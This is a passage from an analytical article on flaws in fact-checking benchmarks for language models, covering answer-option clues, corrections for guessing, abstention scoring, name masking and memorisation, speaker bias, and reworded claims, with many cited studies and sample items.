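A model can discard A because it is implausible and C because the name does not fit the date, without any information about Collins. Only the choice between B and D tests whether the model has the facts, and a model without them has an even chance of picking the right answer.

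The item would be easier still if D read "The figure is wrong," because B would then be the longest option and the only one with a qualification. Test makers can easily create this problem, since they tend to take the right answer from a carefully worded article and then write the wrong ones quickly. Negation can also be a clue. Fact-checkers who reject a claim often write that there is "no evidence" for it or that something "did not" happen. If the distractors are all positive statements, a model can pick the negative one without reading the question.

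D is a good distractor because it has the same structure as B and a similar length, and differs only in its facts. However, someone has to check CQ's vote analysis to confirm that D is false, which is more work than inventing something absurd.

### Scores without the question

A simple way to find such clues is to hide the question and see how often a program can still identify the right answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging by the Cover* with TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models could succeed on an earlier multiple-choice version by picking the odd one out among the options, so in 2025 its makers replaced it with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. The new version has 790 pairs.

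The program they trained never saw the questions and had no information about the world. It received six numbers for each answer:

- how many negations the answer contains
- whether it opens with a negation
- how often it uses hedging words
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how varied the vocabulary is

The program was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the six numbers into a probability that the answer is true. The researchers split the pairs into fifths and tested it on each fifth after training it on only the other four. It classified 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

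Most of that came from negation. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%, while leaving out any other single feature lowered it by less than one point. The questions are about popular misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but they argue that negation should not reveal so much about the right answer in a general test of truthfulness. A political test has the same problem, because a large share of the claims that fact-checkers examine are false.

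They ran the same program on 13 other benchmarks and compared them by AUC, the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.715 on TruthfulQA and 0.973 on HaluEval, which tests whether models notice invented answers. HaluEval's AUC was so high because its false answers averaged 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. In TruthfulQA, by contrast, the true answers tend to be longer. On FEVER, a collection of claims written from Wikipedia that researchers use to train fact-checking systems, the AUC was at least 0.578.

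To clean TruthfulQA, the researchers wrote a procedure called Audit-Prune, which removes the pairs that teach the program the most. It gives each pair a score:

b = Σ |β| × |Δz|

The sum runs over the six features. Δz is the difference between the pair's true and false answers on a feature, in standard deviations, and β is the weight the program gives that feature. A feature counts only if the difference points in the same direction as in the benchmark as a whole. For example, true answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations on average, so a pair whose true answer has two negations and whose false answer has none gets a high score. If only the false answer has negations, negation adds nothing to the score.

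Audit-Prune deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the program on the rest, recalculates the scores and repeats this until AUC is no higher than 0.53. Then it goes back through the deleted pairs and restores any that do not push AUC above 0.53. This left 476 pairs, on which the program was right 52.2% of the time.

That figure alone is weak evidence that the cleaning worked, since the procedure keeps deleting pairs until the program fails. A better test used 131 new question pairs with the clues reversed, so that the false answers were long, hedged and full of negations and the true answers were short positive statements. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on top of nine language models, once with all 790 pairs and once with the 476 left after cleaning. The classifier on Llama-3.2-3B was right on 26.7% of the reversed pairs after training on the full set and on 45.0% after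 training on the cleaned one. Training on 476 randomly chosen pairs gave 24.2%, so the improvement came from which pairs the procedure removed. Eight of the nine classifiers improved, five of them by more than chance would explain, but two were still below 50%. The researchers also told a language model to write another 131 pairs with naturally phrased answers, without shaping them for or against the clues. On these pairs, cleaning made no reliable difference to any of the nine classifiers.

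Cleaning also preserved most of the ranking of 14 open models, with a rank correlation of 0.915 between the cleaned and full benchmarks. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. The procedure removes the six clues with a modest effect on the ranking, but it cannot remove clues that it does not measure. Chandak and colleagues (2025), whose result Namjoo and colleagues cite, trained a small language model on the answer options alone and reached 83% on the same version of TruthfulQA.

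The 83% is hard to interpret, though, because a language model can use information from its training to reject "The Earth is flat" without seeing any question. When the options are statements about the world, part of its options-only score comes from that information. The six-feature program has no such information, so its score understates the clues available, while the language model's score overstates them. Test makers could give readers a range by reporting both scores.

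### What a guess is worth

As the Collins item shows, multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of the questions in a test with four options per question. On the other 60%, it can rule out two of the three distractors, as with A and C above, and it guesses between the remaining two options. Half of those guesses are right, which adds 30 points, so the model scores 70%.

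The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. If K is the share it knows and n the number of options, its score S is:

S = K + (1 − K) / n

Solving for K gives:

K = (S − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With a score of S = 0.70 and n = 4 options, the correction for guessing, (S − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), gives 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60, although the model knows only 40% of the answers. The formula gives the right result only if n is the number of options the model has not ruled out, which can't be determined from the score alone. Here that number is 2, and the result is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40.

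| What the model does when it does not know | Score | Knowledge according to the usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 55% | 40% |
| Rules out one distractor, then guesses | 60% | 47% |
| Rules out two distractors, then guesses | 70% | 60% |
| Always picks a popular falsehood | 40% | 20% |

In every row, the model can answer 40% of the questions without guessing. The last row matters for political claims because a model can choose a widely believed distractor more often than it would by chance. The corrected score is then too low.

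Ruling out distractors can take knowledge, so the extra points a model gains this way are sometimes deserved. A model that rejects option C because Biden was no longer president has used a relevant fact. But its score depends as much on how the distractors were written as on its information about the claims, and a test maker could raise or lower the score by changing only the wrong answers.

Some researchers skip the correction. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) offered the correct answer, an irrelevant one and "Unsure", and counted every correct pick as a fact the model knew. For the model above, 30 of its 70 correct answers would be lucky guesses. The "Unsure" option reduces the problem only if the model chooses it instead of guessing.

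Repeating each question with the options in a different order helps more. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025), a study of how models handle false claims in circulation, uses 3,456 multiple-choice questions and includes versions with the options reordered. If a test counted an answer as correct only when the model gave it in four different orders, a model guessing between two options would pass one time in 16. The imaginary model would score 44%, close to the share of answers it knows. This assumes that each guess is independent. A model that picked the same wording in every order would pass or fail all four together.

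Ruling out some verdict labels improves a model's odds of guessing the right one. A model that can tell only that a claim belongs in the lower half of the Truth-O-Meter, and guesses at random among Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, will be right one time in three, compared with one time in six if it guessed among all six labels.

### Letting the model decline

A test can let a model decline to judge a claim when it lacks the facts. Saju and colleagues instructed their five models to answer "true" or "false", or "no verdict" if they could not decide. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, had the highest accuracy at 73.3%, but it declined to judge 43.0% of the claims. Because it judged only 57%, the accuracy figure must cover only those claims. Reading all five models' accuracy figures this way gives the following shares of the 61,514 claims.

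| Model | Published accuracy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.4% | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 34% | 30% | 37% |

GPT-3.5, the older model, gave far more right verdicts than GPT-4o, but also far more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. If a right verdict earns one point and declining earns nothing, GPT-4o scores higher when a wrong verdict loses more than about 1.6 points. A newsroom that publishes the verdicts would probably set a higher penalty, while someone using the model to sort claims for human checkers might set a lower one.

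If both models had been forced to give a verdict on every claim, and had done no better than a coin toss on the claims they had declined, GPT-3.5 would have been right on 66% and GPT-4o on 63%, reversing their order. But GPT-4o may have declined many claims that it would have judged correctly, and the published figures do not show whether it did.

According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers use two numbers to describe a system that may decline to give a verdict, its coverage (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases. For GPT-4o they were 57% and 27%. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, reports both for a system that searches the web and may answer "uncertain". It decided 89 of 95 claims (93.7%), getting 87 right (97.8%) and 2 wrong. Yang's ordinary accuracy figure, 91.6%,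 counts the six uncertain answers as errors. Deciding those six by coin toss would be expected to give 90 right answers and 5 wrong ones, raising accuracy to about 95% but more than doubling the number of wrong verdicts.

Five of the six claims that Yang's system declined to judge had evidence from a low-reliability source category, which would make a careful checker hesitate. Other systems are worse at choosing when to decline. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* summarises research on answering questions from supplied texts, in which large models tended to give a wrong answer when the text was insufficient, and small ones sometimes declined to answer when it was sufficient. A model's stated confidence was not a reliable guide either.

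PolitiFact has no "cannot tell" rating because it places the burden of proof on the speaker, so a model tested on its archive can never be marked correct for declining to rate a claim. DeVerna and colleagues added "Not enough information" to the six ratings to see whether models would signal uncertainty, but left it out of the labels averaged in macro-F1. They probably still counted the declined claims. If so, declining lowers recall for the correct label, while a wrong rating also lowers precision for the label the model chose. Their score would then penalize declining, but less than a wrong rating.

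A fact-checking system's "not enough information" verdicts can come from its rules as well as its language model. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a system in which a language model judges a claim from retrieved passages, and fixed rules then check that its verdict can be traced to one of them. The rules sometimes replaced the model's verdict with "not enough information", and in the final scores this looked the same as the model being overcautious. The researchers could separate the two only by recording each verdict before and after the rules applied. Given the same passages, models with 27 and 122 billion parameters declined to judge more of the claims that had a definite answer than a model with 9 billion did. Some of this extra caution may have been justified, because nobody had checked that the passages were sufficient.

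## Names in the claim: clue, memory trigger or needed information

The names in a claim can also change what a test measures. The test item made from Graham Platner's speech names him as the speaker and Susan Collins and Donald Trump as the people the claim is about. Each name could help a model match the published verdict.

A name in a claim can be a clue to the verdict. If fact-checkers have rated most claims by or about someone false, "false" is a good guess for the next one. A name can also trigger a memory, since a model whose training data included Sherman's article may connect "Collins" and "95%" with "Mostly True". Finally, a name can supply information that any checker needs, because nobody can look up how often a senator votes with a president without knowing who they are.

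Researchers change or hide names and ask the model again to try to tell whether a name serves as a clue, a memory trigger or needed information. This works fairly well for identifying clues, but memory triggers and needed information are much harder to separate because hiding a name removes both.

### Whose names go with which verdicts

Mentions of politicians weakly predict verdicts. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, collected 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had rated between 2008 and 2023 and searched them for the names of 3,703 Republicans and Democrats. About 27% named at least one. Counting half-true statements as false, and controlling for the year, the fact-checker, the length of the statement and the time until the next election, they found that the odds of naming a politician were 1.20 times as high for false statements as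 for true ones. The odds ratio was 1.88 for naming mainly Democrats and 0.74 for naming mainly Republicans.

These are ratios of odds, not of probabilities, and how much they help a guesser depends on the mix of verdicts. Suppose 70% of the statements that do not name Democrats are false. With a ratio of 1.88, about 81% of those naming Democrats would be false, so "false" would be the best guess either way. If 50% of the statements that do not name Democrats were false, 65% of those naming them would be, and the same calculation for Republicans would give 42%. Guessing from the name alone would then be right more often than a coin toss. Balancing a test's verdicts overall can therefore make this clue more useful, unless they are also balanced for each party.

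The pattern also changed over time. The ratio for Republicans was about 23% lower during Trump's first term than during Barack Obama's presidency, so a program trained on one period would apply a slightly wrong rule to the next. Chuai and colleagues studied only statements that fact-checkers had picked, so the ratios may reflect what people say about each party, what fact-checkers choose to check, or both.

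The speaker's party is also a clue to the verdict. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) used 3,547 statements from Liar, the PolitiFact collection, all made by Republicans or Democrats and rated True or False. Of the Republicans' statements, 1,299 were false and 808 true, and of the Democrats', 633 were false and 807 true. A program that answered "false" for every Republican and "true" for every Democrat would be 59% accurate, five points above always answering "false".

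For some individuals the link is much stronger. The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news outlet, counted 54 PolitiFact ratings of Trump between 1 January and 22 October 2025. Fifty were in the lower half of the scale and the other four were Half True. The outlet presents this as evidence of partisan targeting, but the count cannot show whether the pattern comes from which claims PolitiFact chose, how it rated them or what Trump said. Whatever the cause, a model tested on these claims could match 93% of the verdicts by answering "false" whenever it saw his name as the speaker.

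### Changing only the speaker

Researchers test whether a chatbot's own associations match these patterns by keeping the claim fixed and varying what they tell the model about the speaker. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* did this with the 3,547 Liar statements and several models that are now old.

| Model | Statement alone | With speaker's name | With party | With both |
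|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.7% | 70.6% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.5% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 62.2% | 63.2% | 62.2% | 61.6% |

A fourth model, Llama 2, answered 73% of the questions when it saw only the statement and 4% when it also saw the party, so its accuracy figures mean little.

GPT-3.5 did not use the party as the archive's pattern would suggest. If it had become more likely to answer "false" for Republicans, its accuracy on their statements would probably have risen, because 62% of them were false. Instead, its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 58.9%. GPT-4's gain of three points is harder to interpret, because the speaker's name may have been a clue to the verdict, helped the model recall an article or made clear who "I" and "my state" referred to.

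Experiments with unnamed or invented speakers avoid some of this confusion, because the model cannot have read anything about them. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) identified the speakers of 8,243 Liar statements only by job title, in neutral, male and female versions ("Judge", "Male Judge", "Female Judge"). Six models judged every version. The share of statements whose verdict differed between versions ranged from 9.8% for Qwen-3 14B to 35.1% for Llama-3.2 3B.

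Those figures probably overstate the effect of gender. The models ran at their default settings, which normally include some randomness, so asking the same question twice would also change some verdicts. The net difference was much smaller. Error rates for male and female speakers differed by at most 2.8 percentage points, and the direction varied by model. Removing the name can also make a claim impossible to check. Nobody can verify "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled" without knowing which representative said it, and GPT-4.1 Mini rated it false when the speaker was a "Male U.S. Representative" and true when she was a "Female U.S. Representative".

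AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, dealt with both problems by leaving out first-person claims and measuring how much models react to details that cannot affect whether a claim is true. They attached invented social media profiles to PolitiFact claims and changed only the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant. In October 2026 they ran 800 such claims through seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model called claims false more often when the poster had a lower-status job; the share of "false" answers was between zero and 1.1 percentage points lower for those posters.

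The models did respond to the poster's fact-checking record, which arguably should count. When the profile stated that fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false, the six models that rated how likely the claim was to be false on a 0–100 scale raised their ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points. But the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed, so a benchmark that records only verdicts would miss most of this effect.

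AlDahoul and Zaki also compared open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One widely reused training recipe created a slight suspicion of lower-status posters, an effect of less than one percentage point. In an earlier run, training had shifted a model's reaction to the poster's favourite colour by about as much, so the status effect may be random drift rather than prejudice.

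They tested party labels only on the open models. They put "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or nothing in the profile, and used 552 politically neutral claims so that the label would not interact with the subject. After training, two Llama-based models rated the Republican-labelled posts as less likely to be true, relative to the Democratic-labelled ones, than they had before, while OLMo-2 32B shifted the other way. The largest shift was about two and a half points for a claim on which the model was undecided. AlDahoul and Zaki cite another study in which deployed assistants rated Republicans' posts as less accurate, but those were real posts, which differ in content as well as author.

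Party labels also affect judgements that no fact can settle. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) added Austrian party names to identical sentences and had models label how positive the sentences were. Left-wing party names made the ratings more positive, and right-wing names made them more negative. Human coders in an earlier study had reacted only to the parties at the two extremes. People do rely on party labels, but research reviewed in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of how models react to Spanish party leaders' posts, found that citizens with information about a policy weigh it at least as heavily as the party attached to it.

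### Hiding every name

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses entity masking, which replaces names with placeholders, to see how far answers depend on all the names in an item, not just the speaker's. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that fact-checkers had examined. Lu and Setiawan kept those labelled "Supported" or "Refuted" and dropped 241 in which their software found no names, leaving 819 supported and 1,735 refuted claims, 2,554 in total.

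Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, judged each claim twice, once as written and once masked. It received no evidence and had to answer "True" or "False". The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Names shown | Names hidden | Always answering "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims answered "True" | 345 (42.1%) | 107 (13.1%) | 0 |
| Refuted claims answered "False" | 1,468 (84.6%) | 1,626 (93.7%) | 1,735 (100%) |
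| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |

With the names hidden, recall on the supported claims fell by 29 points, but accuracy fell by only three. The model answered "True" to about 216 claims instead of 612. It got 238 fewer supported claims right and 158 more refuted ones, a net loss of 80 correct answers out of 2,554. Because the test has more than twice as many refuted claims as supported ones, a nine-point gain on the refuted claims offset most of the 29-point loss on the supported ones.

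The gain came from the model answering "False" more often to all claims, not from getting better at spotting falsehoods. Its accuracy ended up the same as that of a program that always answers "False". Macro-F1 reflects this change because F1 dropped from 0.48 to 0.21 for supported claims and stayed at 0.80 for refuted claims.

### Lost memory or lost meaning

Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the drop to memory. Many of the claims date from 2020, and the model's training data included later reports of how events turned out, which they think the names helped it recall. Because masking also makes a claim harder to check, they repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, a model that could not have memorised the outcomes. Its training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims were made. They also ran phi-4, a Microsoft model whose training data does cover the period.

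| Model | Recall on supported claims, names shown | Names hidden | Change in probability of "True", supported claims | Change, refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42.1% | 13.1% | −0.279 | −0.089 |
| phi-4 | 27.7% | 3.9% | −0.250 | −0.075 |
| GPT-2-XL | 39.4% | 68.6% | +0.087 | +0.096 |

Masking moved GPT-2-XL towards "True", so Lu and Setiawan concluded that lost information alone does not cause a collapse towards "False". They then considered whether masking might shift each model towards the answer it tends to give. That shift should affect supported and refuted claims about equally, as it did for GPT-2-XL. In the two newer models, the probability of "True" fell about three times as much on supported claims as on refuted ones, which they took as evidence of memorised outcomes.

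The experiment shows that the newer models' correct "True" answers depended heavily on names. The evidence that they had memorised the outcomes is weaker, mainly because of the control, GPT-2-XL. With the names shown, it was 60.6% accurate, seven points below always answering "False". Going by that figure, it answered "True" to about 29% of the refuted claims and 39% of the supported ones. Because it could hardly tell the two groups apart, it had little ability to lose when the names were removed, whatever its training data contained.

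Evidence from other tests supports this objection. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, hid names in eleven general benchmarks and found that stronger models' scores fell more. Qwen2.5-72B dropped 6.9 points on average, while Teuken-7B, the weakest of the five models, dropped 2.3. Qwen3-14B and GPT-2-XL may therefore differ partly because one is a capable model and the other a weak one.

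The uneven fall across supported and refuted claims does not settle the matter either. A model that had never seen how any of the 2020 stories ended, but had good background information about the people and countries involved, could sometimes recognise a true claim if it included names. Without names it could not, so its probability of "True" would drop mostly for true claims. The probability also has less room to drop for refuted claims, where it was presumably lower to begin with.

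The masked claims show how much meaning masking removed. "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became "[GPE_1] has developed a new vaccine to fight [PERSON_1]". GPE stands for a country, city or other political unit, and the software had mistaken Covid-19 for a person. Qwen3-14B's probability of "True" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. "False" was a reasonable answer to the masked sentence, since nobody develops a vaccine against a person. The same thing happened with a claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020. After masking, the claim was that some rapper was running for president of some country in some year's elections, which is unlikely to be true of a rapper picked at random.

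The model also had to answer "True" or "False", with no "unable to judge" option. A person given the same choice would probably answer "False" to most such sentences, even without remembering any verdict. Adding the third option would have helped to separate uncheckable claims from those the model still judged false.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in finance but interpreted it in the opposite way. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, they had models predict credit-rating downgrades from company texts, a task where a well-known worry is that models have already learned the outcomes in training. The models did better with the original texts than with anonymised ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that this was because masking had removed informative names and numbers and changed how the models interpreted what remained, not because of hindsight. Their result does not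 carry over directly to political claims, since a company report contains a lot of evidence and the AVeriTeC claims in this test came with none. But it does mean that a drop after masking does not prove memorisation.

A cleaner control would keep the same model, Qwen3-14B, and repeat the masking test on claims made after its training data ends. The model would have its usual background information, but its training data could not include the outcomes. If hiding names reduced recall much less on the new claims than on the old ones, the difference would be a fair estimate of what memory contributes, provided the two sets were equally difficult and had similar shares of true claims. If recall fell by the same amount on both sets, the names were mostly supplying information. Lu and Setiawan suggest future work that uses claims from after the cutoff to test a system trained to rely less on memory.

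### Changing names without losing the claim

Other controls remove less of the meaning. The Platner item shows what each one does to the claim.

| Change | What the model sees | Can someone still check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the speaker | Sen. Susan Collins votes "with Donald Trump 95% of the time." | Yes |
| Change the speaker | The same sentence, attributed to a Republican | Yes |
| Replace all names with placeholders | Sen. PERSON_1 votes "with PERSON_2 95% of the time." | No |
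| Change the person discussed | The same sentence about another Republican senator | Yes, but it needs a new verdict |

Removing the speaker is the simplest option, and almost all claims can still be checked, apart from those in the first person. But it does not address the names inside the claim, which the fact-check depends on in this example.

When researchers need placeholders, numbering them helps. Deußer and colleagues compared several ways of replacing names, testing GPT-4o mini on a benchmark of reasoning problems set in long texts. The model scored 0.70 when each person and place had its own numbered placeholder, 0.58 when only a category such as "city" replaced the name, and 0.52 when a blank marker did. Lu and Setiawan's placeholders were already numbered, so confusion between names does not explain their result.

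Numbered placeholders still can't replace the information in a name. In one of Deußer and colleagues' examples, the software hid "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Telling models that the text had been anonymised made no clear difference. Supplying documents didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a benchmark of questions to be answered from retrieved texts. A masked fact-checking test that included evidence might therefore also measure how well the model copes with placeholders.

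Hiding names can also raise scores. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, four of the five models improved, Llama 3.1 by eight points. Deußer and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that names can trigger wrong associations learned in training. But the wording of TruthfulQA's answers also contains clues that do not depend on names, and a model may rely on these more when it can no longer use the question.

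Swapping a name for another real one keeps the sentence natural. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes this for company texts, so that a model cannot connect them with events it has read about. Swapping works when the label depends on the rest of the text, but a political claim is usually about the person named, so a swap creates a new claim. Most Republican senators voted with Trump on every vote in the 2025 analysis, so replacing Collins with another Republican senator in Platner's sentence would probably make the 95% figure too low. A fact-checker would have to look up the record again, but the new claim would be a demanding test, because a model that had only memorised the verdict on Collins would give the same answer for both senators.

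Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu avoided the extra checking by writing sentences that contain their own evidence. One sentence in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (2026) is about financial disclosures that revealed someone's undisclosed business ties. This describes a conflict of interest whoever the person is, so a change in the model's label can only come from the name. The researchers tested 16 models on such sentences using the names of 984 politicians, and ran similar tests with countries and companies. The models labelled right-wing politicians more negatively and left-wing ones more positively. Training to follow instructions reduced the bias, and larger models were more biased.

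Elbouanani and colleagues checked whether artificial sentences were a fair substitute for real ones by repeating the measurement on existing datasets, including 1,200 statements from Liar in which they varied the source. For one Llama model, the biases measured on the Liar statements and on the artificial sentences correlated at 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the language. This matters for tests that supply evidence, because a name can still influence the model's answer when the text it is given already settles the question.

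In *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Sage and Greco (2026) trained small models to recognise evasive answers in interviews with US presidents, and masking people's names brought no substantial or consistent improvement. Whether an answer is evasive depends mostly on the exchange, but a claim about a voting record cannot be judged without knowing whose record it is.

A smaller change is to keep the person but vary the form of the name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on the same fact using different names for the same person or thing. This separates whether a model has learned a fact from whether it can recall it from a particular name. Changing the senator's name in a fact-checked claim to "Susan Margaret Collins" would not change the claim's truth value or published verdict, so if a model's answer changed, lost meaning could not be the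 reason.

Researchers can also use a control model trained without names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains such models from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. These models learn to read but have very little to recall about any named person. Given the CQ vote analysis and Platner's claim, both with placeholders, such a model would have to work out the verdict from the figures. An ordinary model of the same size and design, given the same documents with the names left in, could also draw on memory and associations. Comparing the two would be fairer than comparing Qwen3-14B with GPT-2-XL, because they would differ mainly in what they had learned about names.

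## Vague, obfuscated and reworded claims

An obfuscated claim is one whose wording hides what exactly the speaker is asserting, or about whom. The wording may be the politician's own, since politicians often speak vaguely, or it may come from researchers, who hide names and reword claims in other ways.

A published verdict already accounts for vagueness in the politician's own statement, because the fact-checkers worked out what the statement meant before they rated it. But if a tester rewords the claim afterwards, the verdict applies to the original wording, and someone has to show that it still fits the new one.

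### What speakers leave open

| What the speaker did | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left out the subject | "The licence fee on the electricity bill was my choice" (Italy, 2023) | Impossible to say without knowing who "my" refers to. It was Matteo Renzi, a former prime minister, and the claim is true |
| Used an undefined term | "Midtown crime is up by 30 percent the last quarter" | Impossible to say without the city and the date. PolitiFact, which had both, rated it Mostly False |
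| Put a true figure in a misleading setting | Barack Obama's three million new jobs, in a speech about his record | The figure is right, but a president deserves only modest credit for it. PolitiFact settled on Mostly True |
| Omitted something | Graham Platner's claim that Susan Collins votes with Donald Trump 95% of the time | About right for 2025, but it leaves out her opposition on key measures. PolitiFact rated it Mostly True |

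A claim with a missing subject or an undefined term has no definite meaning until someone fills the gap. Obama's and Platner's claims, by contrast, are reasonably clear and their figures are close to correct, but a listener who hears nothing else may draw the wrong conclusion. These claims are half-truths in the broad sense, whatever rating they receive. A correct answer has to accept the figure and supply what is missing.

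Almost every political claim omits something, so a checker needs a way to decide which omissions matter. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, contains a usable rule. A language model formed an impression from a headline and picture alone, then read the full context. The preview counted as misleading if the context substantially changed the impression of what had happened, who was responsible or how serious it was, but not if it only added detail. By this rule, Platner's omission is minor. Someone who learns when Collins opposed Trump will see her as more independent, but she still sided with him on most votes.

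A second model labeled the same previews, and only those on which both models agreed, over 84%, were kept. This makes the labels more dependable but removes the borderline cases, which make up much of PolitiFact's archive, especially between Half True and Mostly False.

A statement can also be correct in one place and misleading in another. *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2021) discusses a remark by the television host Nancy Grace, who said that premeditation in murder cases like that of Oscar Pistorius "can be formed in the twinkling of an eye". That is roughly true under US law, but Pistorius was on trial in South Africa, which was a key reason PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False.

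They also entered the Midtown claim into Bing word for word and looked only at results older than PolitiFact's article. Among the most relevant were a report on property leasing in Manhattan and one on stolen cars in Springfield. The speaker, Rick Baker, was talking about Florida, but even with "Florida" added, several cities remain possible. A benchmark that copies only the sentence loses the context PolitiFact's reporters had. The correct label may then change from Mostly False to "not enough information", but the answer key still lists Mostly False.

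### Filling the gaps

One remedy is to add the missing information to the claim. Gili and colleagues did this for part of VeryfIT, their Italian true-or-false test. One of them, a master's student in computer science, read the 352 claims in the politically balanced subset and wrote clarified versions of 43, about 12%. They left the rest unchanged to test models on claims as people actually make them.

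One original reads, in translation, "We have 490 grand electors". In the clarified version, the centre-left will have 490 electors in the vote for President of the Republic. "Grand electors" is a familiar term in Italian politics, but Gili and colleagues point out that a reader who doesn't know it might take it to mean large or elderly voters. A correct answer to the original would ask who "we" are and which election the speaker means.

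Comparing a model's verdicts on the original and clarified versions of a claim should help explain its mistakes. A model that misjudges only the original probably had the facts but did not understand the sentence, while one that misjudges both probably lacks the facts.

Gili and colleagues tested the chat versions of two models on four claims, using both the original and clarified wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged two of the originals and GPT-4o misjudged one, while both judged all four clarified versions correctly. This is the expected direction, but very weak evidence. If the wording made no difference and answers changed at random, both of Claude's changes would still be from wrong to right one time in four, and GPT-4o's single change would be one time in two. The four claims are also the paper's own illustrations of unclear wording, not a random sample of the 43. Gili and colleagues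 caution that a model given only part of the context may guess the right verdict.

A larger test followed in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025), a project in which more than 80 contributors assembled and ran Italian benchmarks. The test covered four open models, two developed specifically for Italian.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, with clarified claims | Share of answers that were "true" |
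|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 57.8% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 55.6% | 77% |
| ANITA 8B | 43.3% | 43.3% | under 1% |
| Minerva 7B | 56.7% | 56.7% | almost 100% |

The shares for ANITA and Minerva come from the full set of 2,021 claims. Always answering "true" would be 56.8% accurate on the 352 claims, and no model beat that on the original wording. Only Llama 8B improved on the clarified set, by about four claims, but the paper's appendix gives its score there as 52%, which would be a decline.

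These results don't show that clarification is useless, because a model that answers "true" to nearly everything will do so however clear the claim is. Testing clarification requires models that can tell true claims from false ones, and a set with more than 43 reworded claims. Because the other 309 claims stay the same, even a gain of 20 points on the reworded ones would raise the overall score by only about two and a half points.

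Clarifying a claim can also change it. In another original claim, 796 people in Italy "pay more than 1 million euros". In the clarified version, 796 people declare an income of more than 1 million. If "pay" refers to tax, these are different groups, because someone who pays a million in tax must earn well over a million. The annotator had to choose a meaning, and the choice affects which facts a model needs to answer correctly.

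The change is bigger in a politician's defense of parliament's slow progress on an unnamed task. She says parliament is doing work the constitution assigns to it and is not wasting time. The clarified version states only that the constitution requires parliament to elect members of the Constitutional Court and of the body that oversees judges. This removes the complaint about delay and leaves something closer to a civics question. A model may get this version right only because the claim is easier.

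### Rewording to make it harder

Other testers reword questions to make them harder. *ObfusQAte* (Ghosh, Borah and colleagues, 2025) introduces ObfusQA, a test built from general-knowledge questions, mostly from a trivia collection. The test isn't about politics, but it shows clearly how much wording can affect a score. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each question in three ways, and seven undergraduates checked and corrected the results. The test has 1,024 questions, with 256 in each of the four versions.

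| Version | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Who invented the telephone? | 68.0% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Names replaced by descriptions | Asks who gave people the ability to talk over long distances | 46.5% | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| Distracting alternatives | Also mentions 1876 and rivals such as Edison and Tesla | 25.8% | 26.2% | 29.8% |
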